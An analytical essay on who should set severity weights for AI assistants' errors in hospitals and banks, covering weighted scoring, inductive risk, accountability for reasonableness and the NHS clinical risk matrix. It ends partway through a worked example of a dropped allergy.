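# Who decides how serious an AI assistant's failures are in health care and finance

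## What a severity weight is and how it changes an assistant's score

Hospitals and banks have begun to use AI assistants to answer questions, draft documents, give advice and carry out tasks for staff or customers. Every assistant makes mistakes, and some mistakes do far more damage than others. A severity weight is the number of failures of one kind that count as much as one failure of another kind. It helps determine which assistants pass a test, which incidents get investigated and which risks stay in place.

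Consider a hospital assistant that advises doctors. A doctor describes a patient, and the assistant suggests tests, drugs and follow-up. It may recommend a drug to which the patient is allergic, leave out the one test that would have found a blood clot, or warn of an allergy the patient does not have. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, put 100 written consultations of this kind to 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that search the medical literature. Potentially severe errors turned up in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. (These are harms that could follow if a doctor took the advice as complete, not injuries that anyone observed.)

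A bank assistant fails in different ways. Lloyds Banking Group in Britain asked 7,000 of its staff to test an assistant that can plan and make a customer's payment, according to Bloomberg's *Lloyds Tasks 7,000 Staffers With Testing Out AI Assistant* (2025). Such an assistant might pay the wrong person, give bad advice about which debt to clear first, or answer so slowly that the customer gives up. The Star's *Lloyds pilots AI investment guidance tool as UK regulator studies impact* (2026) adds mis-selling and advice that the bank cannot afterwards explain. No natural unit exists for comparing a missed clot with a needless warning, or a misdirected payment with a slow reply, so somebody has to supply one.

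### The terms

Harm is damage to a person's health, money, rights or well-being. The affected user is the patient or customer who bears the harm, and may never have used the assistant. The deployer is the organisation that puts the assistant into use, such as a hospital or bank, while the developer is the one that built it.

Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, and likelihood is how probable it is that a failure leads to that harm. A harm can be severe but unlikely. For example, a tenfold overdose in a draft prescription is very severe, but it may rarely reach a patient if a pharmacist checks every prescription. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of severity and likelihood (European Commission, *Article 3*).

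A severity scale is an ordered list of defined severity classes, such as minor to catastrophic. A severity weight is a number attached to a class on that scale, and it determines how many failures in another class count as much as one failure in this class. It is distinct from a risk matrix, which is a grid that combines a severity class and a likelihood class into one risk rating, and from an acceptability criterion, which is the rule for which ratings may be left in place.

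### The weighted score

The usual way to use the weights is to multiply, add and divide. For each class of failure, take the weight of the class times the number of failures in it; add these products up; divide by the number of conversations:

score = (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + wₖnₖ) / N

Here w is the weight of a class, n is the number of failures in that class, and N is the number of conversations. A lower score is better.

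Suppose two assistants each handle 1,000 conversations. Assistant A makes 4 severe errors and 60 minor ones. Assistant B makes 10 severe errors and 20 minor ones. If a minor error counts as 1 point and a severe error as w points, A has 4w + 60 points and B has 10w + 20, before dividing by the 1,000 conversations.

| Weight of a severe error (w) | Points for A | Points for B | Better assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
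| 1 | 64 | 30 | B |
| 3 | 72 | 50 | B |
| 6.67 | 86.7 | 86.7 | Tie |
| 10 | 100 | 120 | A |

A makes 6 fewer severe errors than B but 40 more minor ones, so the two tie when one severe error counts as much as 40/6, or about 6.67, minor errors. Anyone who gives a severe error more weight than that should prefer A. Choosing between them therefore requires only deciding whether the weight is above or below 6.67. Committee members whose weights range from 8 to 50 all favor A, even if they don't realize they agree, while members split between 5 and 8 would choose differently.

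The calculation leaves out how likely each error is to reach somebody, which can change which assistant comes out ahead. If the weight is 30 but staff catch nine in ten severe errors and only half of the minor ones, the errors that reach somebody give A 42 points and B 40. B then does better, even though the weight is far above the one at which their original scores tie. A score that counts errors in test answers measures what could go wrong, but how much does go wrong depends on the deployer's own checks.

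### Why an ordered scale is not a set of weights

Most organisations already have a severity scale, often with numbered classes. *Appendix 10 Risk Matrix* (2023), from the NHS trust RDaSH, runs from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. These numbers only rank the classes, so they shouldn't be put straight into the formula. Any rising set of numbers, such as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, would rank the classes in the same order.

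Each assistant's score equals its total number of errors plus (w − 1) times its number of severe errors, which gives 64 + 4(w − 1) for A and 30 + 10(w − 1) for B. Ranking severe errors as worse than minor ones only establishes that w is greater than 1. That is enough to pick the winner only if one assistant has no more total errors and no more severe errors than the other, and fewer of at least one. Here B has fewer errors overall but A has fewer severe ones, so the winner depends on how much more a severe error counts than a minor one.

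Some researchers try to order harms by severity without setting the distance between levels. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue that precise severity scores for AI harms are frequently arbitrary or inconsistent, and they rank harms from ordered classes instead. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of medical chatbots, Doshi (2026) set weights by hand for risky phrases, such as advice to change a dose, and added them up. Within a year, in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) dropped the sum, arguing that severity is "ordinal, not additive", and scored each answer by its single worst feature on a scale from 0 to 5.

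The maximum works well enough within one answer, but comparing whole systems brings back the problem of choosing weights. Doshi's later paper reports an average for each of six models over 200 patient questions, and the averages all fall between 1.24 and 1.43. Averaging gives the severity levels equally spaced weights, so the step from 0 to 1 counts as much as the step from 4 to 5. It is hard to see why a clinician would choose those weights.

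### Where weights enter in practice

Severity weights most visibly affect an assistant's score in release tests. A plain error rate gives every error a weight of 1, which can make very different systems look alike. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 factual questions to 21 openly available models and graded the errors on a nine-grade scale from 0 to 4. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 58.6%, but DeepSeek had a much longer tail of severe errors. By Wang's fitted curves, in the upper part of the scale, the number of errors fell about 13-fold with each extra point of severity for Ministral and only about 4.5-fold for DeepSeek. The ranking of models by their tails depends on having a fine scale. When Wang merged the nine grades into five, the number used in many hospital scales, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original.

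In finance, *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) makes the same criticism of pass-or-fail results in red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its failures. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority now runs a scheme called AI Live Testing, in which it works with firms such as NatWest and Monzo on how to evaluate their systems.

It is less clear how often changing the weights would reverse a real test result. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognise how urgently a patient needs care, provides one example. It recomputed its ranking so that each of four urgency levels counted equally, regardless of how many cases each had. The largest move was three places, and the overall order stayed similar. Weights seem to matter most among systems with similar scores, and buyers often have to choose between such systems.

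Training comes earlier and is harder for outsiders to see. Developers train assistants using rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached, or some other measure of how much to penalize an error. *Beyond Information Seeking* (2026) compares two versions of a medical dialogue model that learns which question to ask a patient next. The versions differed only in whether training penalized all diagnostic errors equally or severe ones more. With heavier penalties for severe errors, the paper's measure of high-severity errors fell from 0.069 to 0.044 and accuracy rose from 91.3% to 93.1%. Each version was trained only once, so the exact gains should be treated with some caution, but the result suggests that a weight can change how an assistant behaves as well as how it scores.

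The decision to escalate to a human depends on a severity weight, even if nobody has written one down. Suppose that missing an emergency is w times as bad as a needless hand-over to a nurse, and that the chance of an emergency is p. Carrying on has an expected harm of w × p, and handing over has an expected harm of 1 − p, so the assistant should hand over whenever p is above 1/(1 + w). That threshold is 25% when w = 3 and about 9% when w = 10, so a hospital that sets it at 9% has in effect chosen a weight of about 10. Some tests reward the hand-over itself. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which covers assistants for cancer-treatment panels, gives part of its score for abstaining when the evidence is uncertain.

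After release, severity weights help to sort incidents. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives the example of an invented financial firm that counts a critical failure three times and a high-severity failure twice. In one month, its credit assistant has one critical and one high-severity failure in 100,000 requests, and its customer chatbot has two high-severity failures in 500,000. The credit assistant gets a warning and the chatbot does not. The difference between their scores comes mostly from the number of requests, although the paper attributes the warning to the weighting. Without weights, the credit assistant's failure rate is already 5 times the chatbot's, and the weights raise that only to 6.25 times.

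Regulators also sort incidents by severity, usually using words rather than numbers. The FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) sets out rules, effective from 18 March 2027, that require a firm to report an operational incident if it reasonably believes the incident poses a risk of "intolerable levels of harm" to consumers. Some firms had asked for numerical thresholds, but the FCA considered these impractical for firms of such different sizes and left the judgement to each firm.

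In sign-off, the last step before use, the deployer accepts whatever risk remains. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the standard known as DCB0160, governs this step for health IT in England, but NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that the current standards do not adequately address AI. A cut-off score means little until the weights are known. Suppose a hospital accepts any assistant that scores below 0.08 per conversation. At w = 3, A and B both pass, with scores of 0.072 and 0.050. At w = 10, both fail, with 0.100 and 0.120. If the hospital instead set a limit of five severe errors per 1,000 conversations, A would pass and B would fail at every weight.

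### Five decisions and four candidates to make them

"Deciding severity" sounds like one act. It is at least five:

1. Which harms count. Wu and colleagues told their raters to consider medical harm to the patient and to ignore financial harm. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of fundamental-rights obligations and serious harm to property.
2. The order of the harms. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses a seven-point scale that puts bankruptcy in the same class as serious injury, and complete financial ruin level with death. Plenty of people would dispute both.
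3. The spacing between them. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test for models that check medical reasoning, turns minor, moderate, major and critical into 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. The same order would fit many other numbers.
4. The class given to a particular failure. Wu and colleagues scored a recommendation as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, and otherwise moved it down a class.
5. The acceptable level, which is the acceptability criterion.

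Each of the five can change the outcome while the other four stay fixed. At w = 8, A beats B by 92 points to 100. If a reviewer reclassifies two of B's severe errors as minor, B's score falls to 86 and B wins, with the weights unchanged. If the hospital decides that minor errors are a nuisance rather than a harm, A wins at any weight. Under Wu and colleagues' ratio of 1:8:24 for mild, moderate and severe harm, A wins if the "minor" errors are classed as mild, and B wins if they are classed as moderate.

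Four groups could make these decisions. Regulators can write definitions that bind every firm or hospital in their field. Firms already make many of the choices, the developer when it trains the assistant and the deployer when it sets a hand-over threshold or signs off a risk. Public hospitals count as firms here because they are also deployers. Experts include clinicians, financial advisers, safety specialists and the researchers who build tests. Affected users are the patients and customers who bear the consequences of the failures. Vei and colleagues find that existing frameworks for assessing AI risk largely overlook them.

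Different groups can make the five decisions. In Wu and colleagues' test, the severity classes came from World Health Organization definitions, practising physicians placed each recommendation in a class, and the researchers chose the spacing.

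## Arguments about who is entitled to set the weights

Wu and colleagues, who built the NOHARM test, decided for themselves that one severe error should count as much as 24 mild ones. Whether they were entitled to do so depends on whether the relative severity of harms is a fact that experts can discover or a value judgement. If it is a fact, experts should set the weights, but medical or technical training gives nobody a special claim to make value judgements. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about the closely related question of whether scientists can do their work without judging how bad it would be to be wrong.

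### Inductive risk

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner 1953) argues that scientists make value judgements as part of their work, and not only as citizens or parents. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be, Rudner argues, depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that is an ethical question. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of being mistaken in accepting a hypothesis inductive risk.

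Rudner compares a factory checking that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with one checking that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The drug factory should demand much more evidence. Routine statistical tests also require a choice about how much evidence is enough. A researcher who uses the customary 5% significance level accepts a false alarm in one of every twenty tests where there is nothing to find, and mathematics does not establish that this is the right rate.

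The rule for when an assistant should hand a conversation to a human is the same argument in numbers. If C_miss is the harm of failing to escalate a real danger and C_false the harm of escalating needlessly, the assistant should escalate when the probability of danger, p, is high enough that

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless escalation, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) showed for the general case that only the ratio of the two harms matters, so doubling both doesn't change the threshold.

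Researchers now use this rule explicitly in medical AI. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a cell sample to an expert. A missed cancer counts as much as 19 needless referrals at the 5% threshold and 2.33 at the 30% threshold. A miss can also be the less serious error. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) concerns whether to depart from the usual order when offering a donated kidney to patients. It tries seven weightings, from 0.1 to 9. With a weighting of 0.5, wrongly departing from the order is half as bad as wrongly keeping to it, so the model keeps to the order only if the probability that this is right is at least two thirds.

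The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the weight from a threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor has a threshold of 10%, and so implicitly treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The choice can be even harder to see in software, because common machine-learning packages count both errors equally unless somebody changes the setting. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) argues that leaving the default in place is itself a value decision. An assistant with equal weights would escalate only when danger is more likely than not.

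Rudner wrote about the moment when a scientist accepts a conclusion. Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that the same problem comes up earlier, when researchers choose a method, sort their data and interpret the results. Her main example is a set of rat liver slides from a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical read the slides first. A pathologist reread them in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and seven more did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Each reading produced different tumour counts.

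The seven pathologists could not agree on how to class the growths, so they voted, and their report described four votes out of seven as a consensus. Calling every borderline growth harmless will understate the danger of dioxin, while calling every one malignant will overstate it. Hiding the doses from the pathologists normally reduces this problem, because any bias then affects all the groups of rats alike. It could not work fully here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers.

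Tests of AI assistants involve the same kind of decision. In Wu and colleagues' test, one dissenting physician out of three was enough to lower an error's rating from severe. That rule makes overstating severity less likely but understating it more likely. Patients might object to this tradeoff even if developers welcome it.

Douglas also limits the argument. The consequences of a mistake can affect how much evidence to ask for, but they are not themselves evidence, so wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. And the values make little difference when there is almost no chance of being wrong.

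### Whether experts can leave the values to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should state how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do about it. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor may want to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet to a pet monkey. The evidence could easily be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so any single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" will be wrong for one of them. Using the stricter standard for both would still give the vet the wrong answer. If the laboratory reports only a probability, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own weights.

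Under this division of labour, an assistant's developer would estimate the chance of an emergency, and someone else would choose the threshold. The arrangement is attractive, and it would largely settle what role experts should have.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who announces a probability of 80% accepts the hypothesis that it is 80%, and must again decide whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he admitted that Rudner's objection was one of the most serious difficulties for his view and might be fatal to it.

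I find the regress less persuasive than the objection from the work that comes before the probability.

The rat-liver slides show why. Anyone who calculated the risk of dioxin from them had to adopt some pathologist's way of sorting borderline growths, and the people using the final figure would never see that choice. Karaca (2021) makes a similar case in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* about AI models that sort people into two classes, such as patients with and without cancer. The data never single out one correct model, so the developers have to decide during training how serious each of the two errors is, and they need social values to do it. Karaca notes that the philosopher Wendy Parker, writing about climate models, thinks such arguments exaggerate the influence of social values on estimates of uncertainty.

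Engineers can separate predicting outcomes from weighing errors better than this debate might suggest. Elkan recommends training a model on the data as they are, then applying the error weights to the probabilities it produces. Vickers and colleagues plot a model's benefit at every plausible threshold. In their hypothetical prostate example, the model does better than the alternatives at every threshold above 2 or 3%, so doctors who weigh errors quite differently can agree to use it.

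An assistant that talks to patients is a harder case, because it usually gives advice without a probability. If it tells someone that a headache can wait until Monday, it has already applied a threshold. Developers could train it to hold back from deciding. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes scenarios that don't state how serious one of the two errors would be. The correct response there is to give a probability, say what is missing and make no decision, which is roughly what Jeffrey wanted from scientists.

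Jeffrey's proposal is good advice about keeping probabilities and weights separate so that other people can see and change the weights, but somebody still has to set them. Vickers and colleagues point out that a predicted risk of 40% is useless to people who can't tell whether 40% is high or low. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that scientists who advise governments have to make value judgements for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results.

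### The case for and against each decider

Experts have the best claim to set the factual part of a weight. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that prevents heart attacks but gives 1% of patients a serious side effect. Suppose everyone agrees that the side effect is exactly as bad as a heart attack. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, it is worth giving to patients whose risk is above 10%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%, even though nobody's values have changed. Someone who doesn't know how well a treatment works therefore cannot say how bad it is to miss a patient who needed it.

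That knowledge is not enough to decide how to weigh one kind of failure against another. A cardiologist may know how often a missed clot kills, but has no special authority on how many needless scans are worth accepting to prevent one death. Experts may also share a professional outlook that their patients don't, and experiments with raters show that they often disagree with one another about severity.

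Regulators can claim authority from the law and, through it, from voters. They can also bind every firm at once, which stops firms from competing by lowering their weights. But they have difficulty writing rules detailed enough to fit different cases. In Elkan's card-payment example, refusing a genuine payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while approving a fraudulent one costs the whole amount. With Elkan's other figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 15%, but a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%. A rulebook with one weight for "missed fraud" would be wrong for at least one of these payments. The FCA declined to put numbers on intolerable harm for a similar reason.

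Regulators may also be captured, which means they come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. This can happen without corruption. According to Douglas, the state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the paper industry asked for the 1990 reading of the rat-liver slides. The new reading may have been better, but the industry had decided that the slides needed another look. A regulator that relies on banks to report their own incidents depends on them in much the same way.

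A hospital or bank knows things about its assistant that no regulator does, such as how many dangerous prescriptions its pharmacists catch. It may also have to pay compensation, which gives it a reason to take severe errors seriously. But a firm tends to count only the costs it bears itself. Elkan discusses a cost table for a set of German loan data in which lending to someone who defaults costs 5 and refusing someone who would have repaid costs 1. To minimize expected cost, the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 1/6, or about 17%. The 1 is the bank's lost profit, and the table leaves out the harm to the applicant who is refused. Adding 2 for that harm raises the threshold to 3/8, or 37.5%, so more people get loans.

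(Elkan's own complaint about the table is that it measures a missed profit and an actual loss from different starting points. This leaves the threshold unchanged but distorts the totals: two sets of four customers whose results really differ by 8 appear to differ by 6. Severity weights can go wrong in the same way if one harm is a loss and another is a benefit that never came.)

A firm can save money by giving missed dangers a low weight, because its assistant can then hand over fewer conversations and the firm can employ fewer people to take them. Liability corrects this only when somebody can trace the harm back to the assistant. Most of the severe errors Wu and colleagues found were omissions, and a patient may never learn about a test that nobody suggested. Fear of lawsuits can instead push a firm to escalate nearly everything. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions*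 describes researcher Isaac Kohane's related concern that the people who give feedback during training can build in the priorities of physicians, hospital administrators or insurers.

Affected users have the most direct claim, because they bear the harm. Their weights differ for good reasons. Vickers and colleagues contrast a patient with school-age children, who wants any lethal cancer found early, with one who dislikes invasive procedures. A doctor who uses the same threshold for both will probably get one of them wrong. If the assistant produces a probability, a hospital could in principle let each patient choose a threshold.

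Letting users decide raises two practical problems. The people who volunteer their views may be unlike those who will be harmed, and they may not know enough about the errors they are comparing. For instance, someone who has never heard that a biopsy can cause sepsis will think a needless one does little harm. Panels that recruit by lot and brief their members try to deal with both problems. A third problem remains even if patients are perfectly informed, because the harm from a false alarm often falls on someone else. Every needless hand-over takes up the time of a nurse whom another patient may need, so no patient is entitled to set that weight alone.

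None of the four has a good claim to the whole decision. *Who decides who goes first?*, a paper on allocating scarce health care, suggests first setting out what a fair and legitimate decision requires, then choosing a decision-maker who can meet those requirements.

### Accountability for reasonableness

The best-known list of such requirements comes from health-care rationing. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked how a health system could refuse treatments when people disagreed about the principles for refusing them. They called their answer accountability for reasonableness and later published an update (Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*). According to *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, Daniels had come to think that theories of justice are too general to settle such disputes. Reasonable people will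 go on disagreeing, so those who lose need some other reason to accept the result.

One argument about who is entitled to set the weights is based on legitimacy, which is different from being right. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* gives the example of a fair trial, after which people can accept a "not guilty" verdict as legitimate even if they believe the defendant did it.

The framework has four conditions. The wording of the requirements below follows *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a paper about a hospital in Uganda. The questions adapt those requirements to severity weights.

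| Condition | Requirement | Question for a weighting procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anyone can see the decision and the reasons for it | Can a patient or customer find out the weights and why someone chose them? |
| Relevance | Fair-minded people can agree that the reasons are relevant | Would the reasons stand up in front of the people who bear each kind of error? |
| Revision and appeal | People can challenge the decision, and new arguments can change it | Can someone challenge the weight itself, as well as the rating of a single incident? |
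| Enforcement | Public regulation or a voluntary arrangement makes sure that the other three hold | Who checks, and what can they do if a condition fails? |

"Fair-minded" here describes people who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other. A bank could justify a low weight to such people by citing its staffing costs, since customers also pay for staff. It would be much harder to justify a low weight by saying that the victims rarely complain.

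A hospital that sets a hand-over threshold of 9% without writing down a weight fails at the first question, and patients can hardly appeal against a number they don't know exists. A published test such as Wu and colleagues' does better, because anyone can read the ratio of 1:8:24 and recalculate the scores with a different one. But that is little use to a patient whose hospital simply buys the assistant with the highest score. The FCA explained publicly why it would not set numerical thresholds, but the actual cut-offs are now held by firms, and customers can't see them.

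Researchers have applied the conditions to real decisions. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* looked at a programme to reduce waiting times in Ontario. Most of its expert panels relied on similar reasons, including scientific evidence, but they never spelled those reasons out or applied them consistently. The public took no part, so nobody could tell whether it would have chosen the same reasons. The programme only partly met the relevance condition. In England, *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* set out a plan to check local health-care purchasers against all four conditions with an audit tool, so a similar check of a hospital's severity weights seems feasible.

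A procedure can pass every one of these checks and still produce unjust weights. Imagine a hospital that publishes its weights, hears appeals and submits to inspection. It says it wants to minimise total harm, a reason fair-minded people can accept as relevant. But suppose most of the emergencies the assistant misses are in patients who speak little English. There are few of these patients, so even a large harm to them adds little to the total, and the weights that minimise the total may leave them in danger. Under the relevance condition, both minimising total harm and protecting the worst-off count as reasons, and the condition gives no rule for choosing between them. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* acknowledges that ethicists have reached little consensus on this trade-off.

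Defenders can reply that if justice really leaves a range of weights open, a fair procedure is a sensible way to choose within it. That seems right, but someone must first rule out the weights outside the range. The bioethicist Rid makes a similar point by asking how the procedure is supposed to make decisions fair as well as legitimate. Some protections should therefore be fixed before bargaining over severity weights starts.

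### Combining weights when groups disagree

Even after a fair discussion, groups may hold different weights, and someone must combine them. Take assistants A (4 severe and 60 minor errors in 1,000 conversations) and B (10 and 20) again, which tie at a weight of 6.67. Suppose that five groups give these weights:

| Group | Weight of a severe error | Points for A | Points for B | Better assistant |
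|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | 3 | 72 | 50 | B |
| Doctors | 4 | 76 | 60 | B |
| Regulator | 5 | 80 | 70 | B |
| Patients without serious allergies | 6 | 84 | 80 | B |
| Patients with serious allergies | 30 | 180 | 320 | A |

The average weight is 9.6, so A wins, although four of the five groups prefer B. Averaging reflects how strongly each group feels, but it also lets a group sway the result by exaggerating. If the patients with allergies had answered 15, the average would have been 6.6 and B would have won.

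A less obvious defect of averages is that they depend on how the question was put. Each weight corresponds to an escalation threshold, from 25% for the managers and 20% for the doctors down to about 3% for the patients with allergies. The average of the five thresholds is 15.8%, which corresponds to a weight of only 5.3, so B now wins even though the groups' opinions are the same. A committee that averages should therefore decide whether to average weights or thresholds before it sees the answers.

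The median, or middle answer, is 5, which favours B. With an odd number of groups, the median is the same group's answer whether the groups state weights or thresholds. Nobody gains much by exaggerating, because the median would still be 5 whether the patients with allergies said 30 or 3,000. For the same reason, the median does not reflect how much a minority has at stake.

Both methods depend on how people are divided into groups. If patients with serious allergies make up 5% of all patients, and the hospital merges the two patient groups in proportion to their size, the merged group's average weight is 7.2. The average over the four remaining groups is then 4.8, and B wins. So whoever draws up the list of groups can decide the result without changing any weights.

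A minimum protection is a limit that no average or median can override. Suppose patients with serious allergies have 50 of the 1,000 conversations, and B makes severe errors in 6 of those 50 (12%) while A makes one in 1 (2%). Both assistants would pass a limit of 1% across all patients, but B would fail a limit of 5% within every group, whatever the other groups think.

Such limits are blunt, since no reduction in minor errors can make up for breaking one. Jeffrey discusses a related rule, minimax, which is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. He thought it far too cautious in general but right for some decisions, and admitted that nobody had a good account of which ones. Adopting the highest weight for everyone has the flaw he found in using the child's standard for the monkey. Here it would give four out of five groups the assistant they think is worse. Limits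 seem easier to defend when they cover a few grave harms that one group would otherwise suffer for the convenience of the rest.

The hospital could also publish all five rows without combining them. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a similar proposal for a label that would show how a clinical model behaves in test cases that depend on value judgments. A buyer might see, for example, that a model agrees with most insurers and disagrees with most patients. Readers should not compare points between rows, because a weight of 30 may mean that a group dreads severe errors or that it hardly minds false alarms. Individual patients can also differ from the majority of their group. The hospital would still have to choose an assistant, and if it picked B, it would have to explain its choice to the patients with allergies, who could see from the table that they were outvoted.

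## What clinical safety rules say and what their risk matrix implies

When a hospital in England buys an AI assistant, two mandatory standards already assign much of the responsibility for deciding how serious its failures are. DCB0129 covers the companies that make health software, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use it. Both standards name the people who must set an acceptable level of risk, but leave the level itself to them. The NHS offers those people an example risk matrix to work from.

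### Who has to decide

The manufacturer writes the criteria for acceptable risks under requirement 3.2.1 of DCB0129, and a clinical safety officer approves them under requirement 3.2.2. The officer must be a clinician but is also the manufacturer's employee. Requirement 4.1.2 recommends but does not mandate that a multidisciplinary group analyse what could go wrong. DCB0160 puts parallel duties on the deployer. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 makes compliance a legal duty, but NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards* leaves each organisation to work out how to meet the requirements.

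The regulator sets the procedure but lets firms choose the values, with an expert they employ as a check. Patients have no guaranteed role in this process.

ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices, divides responsibility in a similar way. It requires manufacturers to have objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify any acceptable level (ISO, 2019). Clause 4.2, which Outsourced Pharma (2020) reproduces, makes "top management" responsible for the policy behind those criteria. The policy must be based on regulations and relevant standards, and must take into account the state of the art and "known stakeholder concerns". Patients are presumably stakeholders, but a company that has never asked them about their concerns will not know of many, and the clause does not require it to ask.

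ISO (2020) explains in its companion guidance that the standard emphasizes top management because they can assign authority and provide resources. That is a good reason to make them responsible for the process, but a weaker reason to let them decide how bad a harm is. According to Medical Device HQ's *Policy for establishing criteria for risk acceptability according to ISO 14971:2019*, manufacturers often use a bare risk matrix in place of the policy, which was not the intent of the standard.

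The two regimes differ in what a hospital gets to see. The NHS service that explains digital regulation notes that a device manufacturer can keep its ISO 14971 files private but must disclose the risks that remain in the manual or labelling. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer must give the deployer its clinical safety case, the report containing its argument that the product is safe enough to use. A hospital can therefore read how a supplier rated each hazard, though a patient may find the report harder to obtain.

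Safety teams sometimes include patients. The safety case in the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, which covers the contents of shared care records, lists who attended each meeting. A GP, three nurses and a patient adviser spent five hours on the first hazard workshop in May 2019. The expert review group that also discussed the hazards had eleven clinicians, one person from a county council and no patients.

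### The grid

The same NHS safety case contains the five-by-five risk matrix, which gives ratings from 1 to 5. Severity (which the NHS calls "consequence") runs down the side, and likelihood runs across the top.

| Severity | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
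| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Ratings of 4 and 5 are unacceptable, and the team must eliminate or reduce the risk. A 3 is "undesirable" and acceptable only when further reduction is impractical. A 2 is tolerable if further reduction would cost more than it is worth, and a 1 needs no action. Simplifier's *UK Core Hazard Log*, for a different piece of NHS work, uses an identical grid, so the example seems to have become something of a default.

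The severity classes depend on the injury and on whether it happens to one patient or several:

| Class | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | | Death; permanent life-changing incapacity; severe injury with slow recovery |
| Major | Death; permanent life-changing incapacity; severe injury with slow recovery | Severe injury with quick recovery; severe psychological trauma |
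| Considerable | Severe injury with quick recovery; severe psychological trauma | Minor injury with slow recovery; significant psychological trauma |
| Significant | Minor injury with slow recovery; significant psychological trauma | Minor injury with quick recovery; minor upset; inconvenience |
| Minor | Minor injury with quick recovery; minor upset; inconvenience | |

These classes reflect several value judgements. A patient's death is in the same class as a severe injury that takes a long time to heal. Financial loss is not included. Harm to several patients is always one class higher than the same harm to one patient, whether "several" means two or twenty thousand.

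The likelihood classes have descriptions but no numbers. "Very high" means certain or almost certain, "medium" means possible, and "very low" means a negligible or nearly negligible possibility. A rating of 3 therefore covers both an almost certain inconvenience to one patient and a very small chance that several patients die.

That pairing could be right, even though it looks shocking. A one-in-a-million chance of several deaths might well matter less than an inconvenience that is certain to happen. But nobody can tell from the grid how much weight it gives each level of severity. Swapping its rows and columns would leave every rating unchanged, so one step up in severity counts the same as one step up in likelihood. If each likelihood class is ten times as probable as the one below, severity weights of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 fit the grid closely. If each is five times as probable,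 the weights that fit are 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Several deaths count as much as 10,000 inconveniences in the first case and 625 in the second, and the grid doesn't specify how far apart the likelihood classes are.

The rule for a rating of 2 also hides a weight, expressed in money. Suppose an automatic cross-check of drug allergies would cost a hospital £200,000 a year and prevent one severe reaction every five years. A hospital that calls the risk tolerable and declines to buy the check has valued a severe reaction at less than £1 million. It may be right to do so, since the money could pay for nurses, but a patient who read the hazard log would see only the rating of 2 and not this valuation.

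### A dropped allergy

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Suppose a patient mentions having had a serious reaction to penicillin years ago, but the draft leaves it out and the doctor approves it without noticing. Another doctor later checks the note, sees no allergy and prescribes penicillin.

Many such omissions will do no harm, because the allergy may already be elsewhere in the record, a pharmacist may ask about it, or the patient may mention it. When harm follows, it could be a rash or a death, and the team has to decide which outcome to rate.

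| What happens | Class | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
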